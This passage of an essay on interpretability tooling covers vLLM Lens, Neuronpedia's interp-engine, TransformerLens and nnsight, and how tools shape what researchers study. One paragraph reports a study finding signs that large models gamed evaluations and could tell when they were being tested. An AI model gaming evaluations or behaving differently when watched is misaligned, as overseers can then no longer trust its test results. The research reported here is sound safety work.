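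Large models are harder to work with because vLLM, to run quickly, packs words from many requests into one calculation. A hook receives a single block of numbers, and its code must identify which rows belong to which request. An error there could apply one prompt's edit to another. In spring 2026 the developers of vLLM Lens found that AI agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, which have little documentation. By the end of August Neuronpedia had finished its engine with AI help, so the work was already getting easier, at least for people who knew what to ask for and how to check it.

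Shared tools keep an advantage over private code because their outputs are more likely to be checked. Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability engines. Lin writes that the team found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped fix them. A researcher whose agent writes private code for one paper would have to do this checking themselves, and many won't. Agents may also bring shared tools more users, since Lin suggests that people simply tell their agent which library to use.

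### Tools and the choice of what to study

Researchers tend to run the experiments that a popular tool makes easy. TransformerLens focused on small models, so it may have widened the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found between the models researchers study and the best ones. It cannot be the only cause, since most academics couldn't have run the larger models anyway. But Larson admits that support for new models lagged behind the field, and this gave researchers a reason to settle for older ones.

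Researchers limited to small models can miss behaviour that matters for safety. The developers of vLLM Lens cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs of gaming in evaluations of GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, and signs that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, could tell when it was being tested. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

vLLM Lens, a newer tool, works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. It supports steering, which pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and probes, small classifiers that look for signs of something such as deception in the activations. But it can't show which attention head moved a piece of information from one word to another. Its developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for other work and say they will add features as they find uses for them.

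If a tool steers 100 people towards a less useful question, the loss grows with the number of users just as the savings do, and a count of hours saved wouldn't show it. Having several tools with different strengths gives some protection, and they also help reveal errors in one another, as Neuronpedia found. But each needs maintainers, and TransformerLens has struggled to keep more than one. An engineer would probably do more good by joining one of the four existing tools than by starting a fifth.
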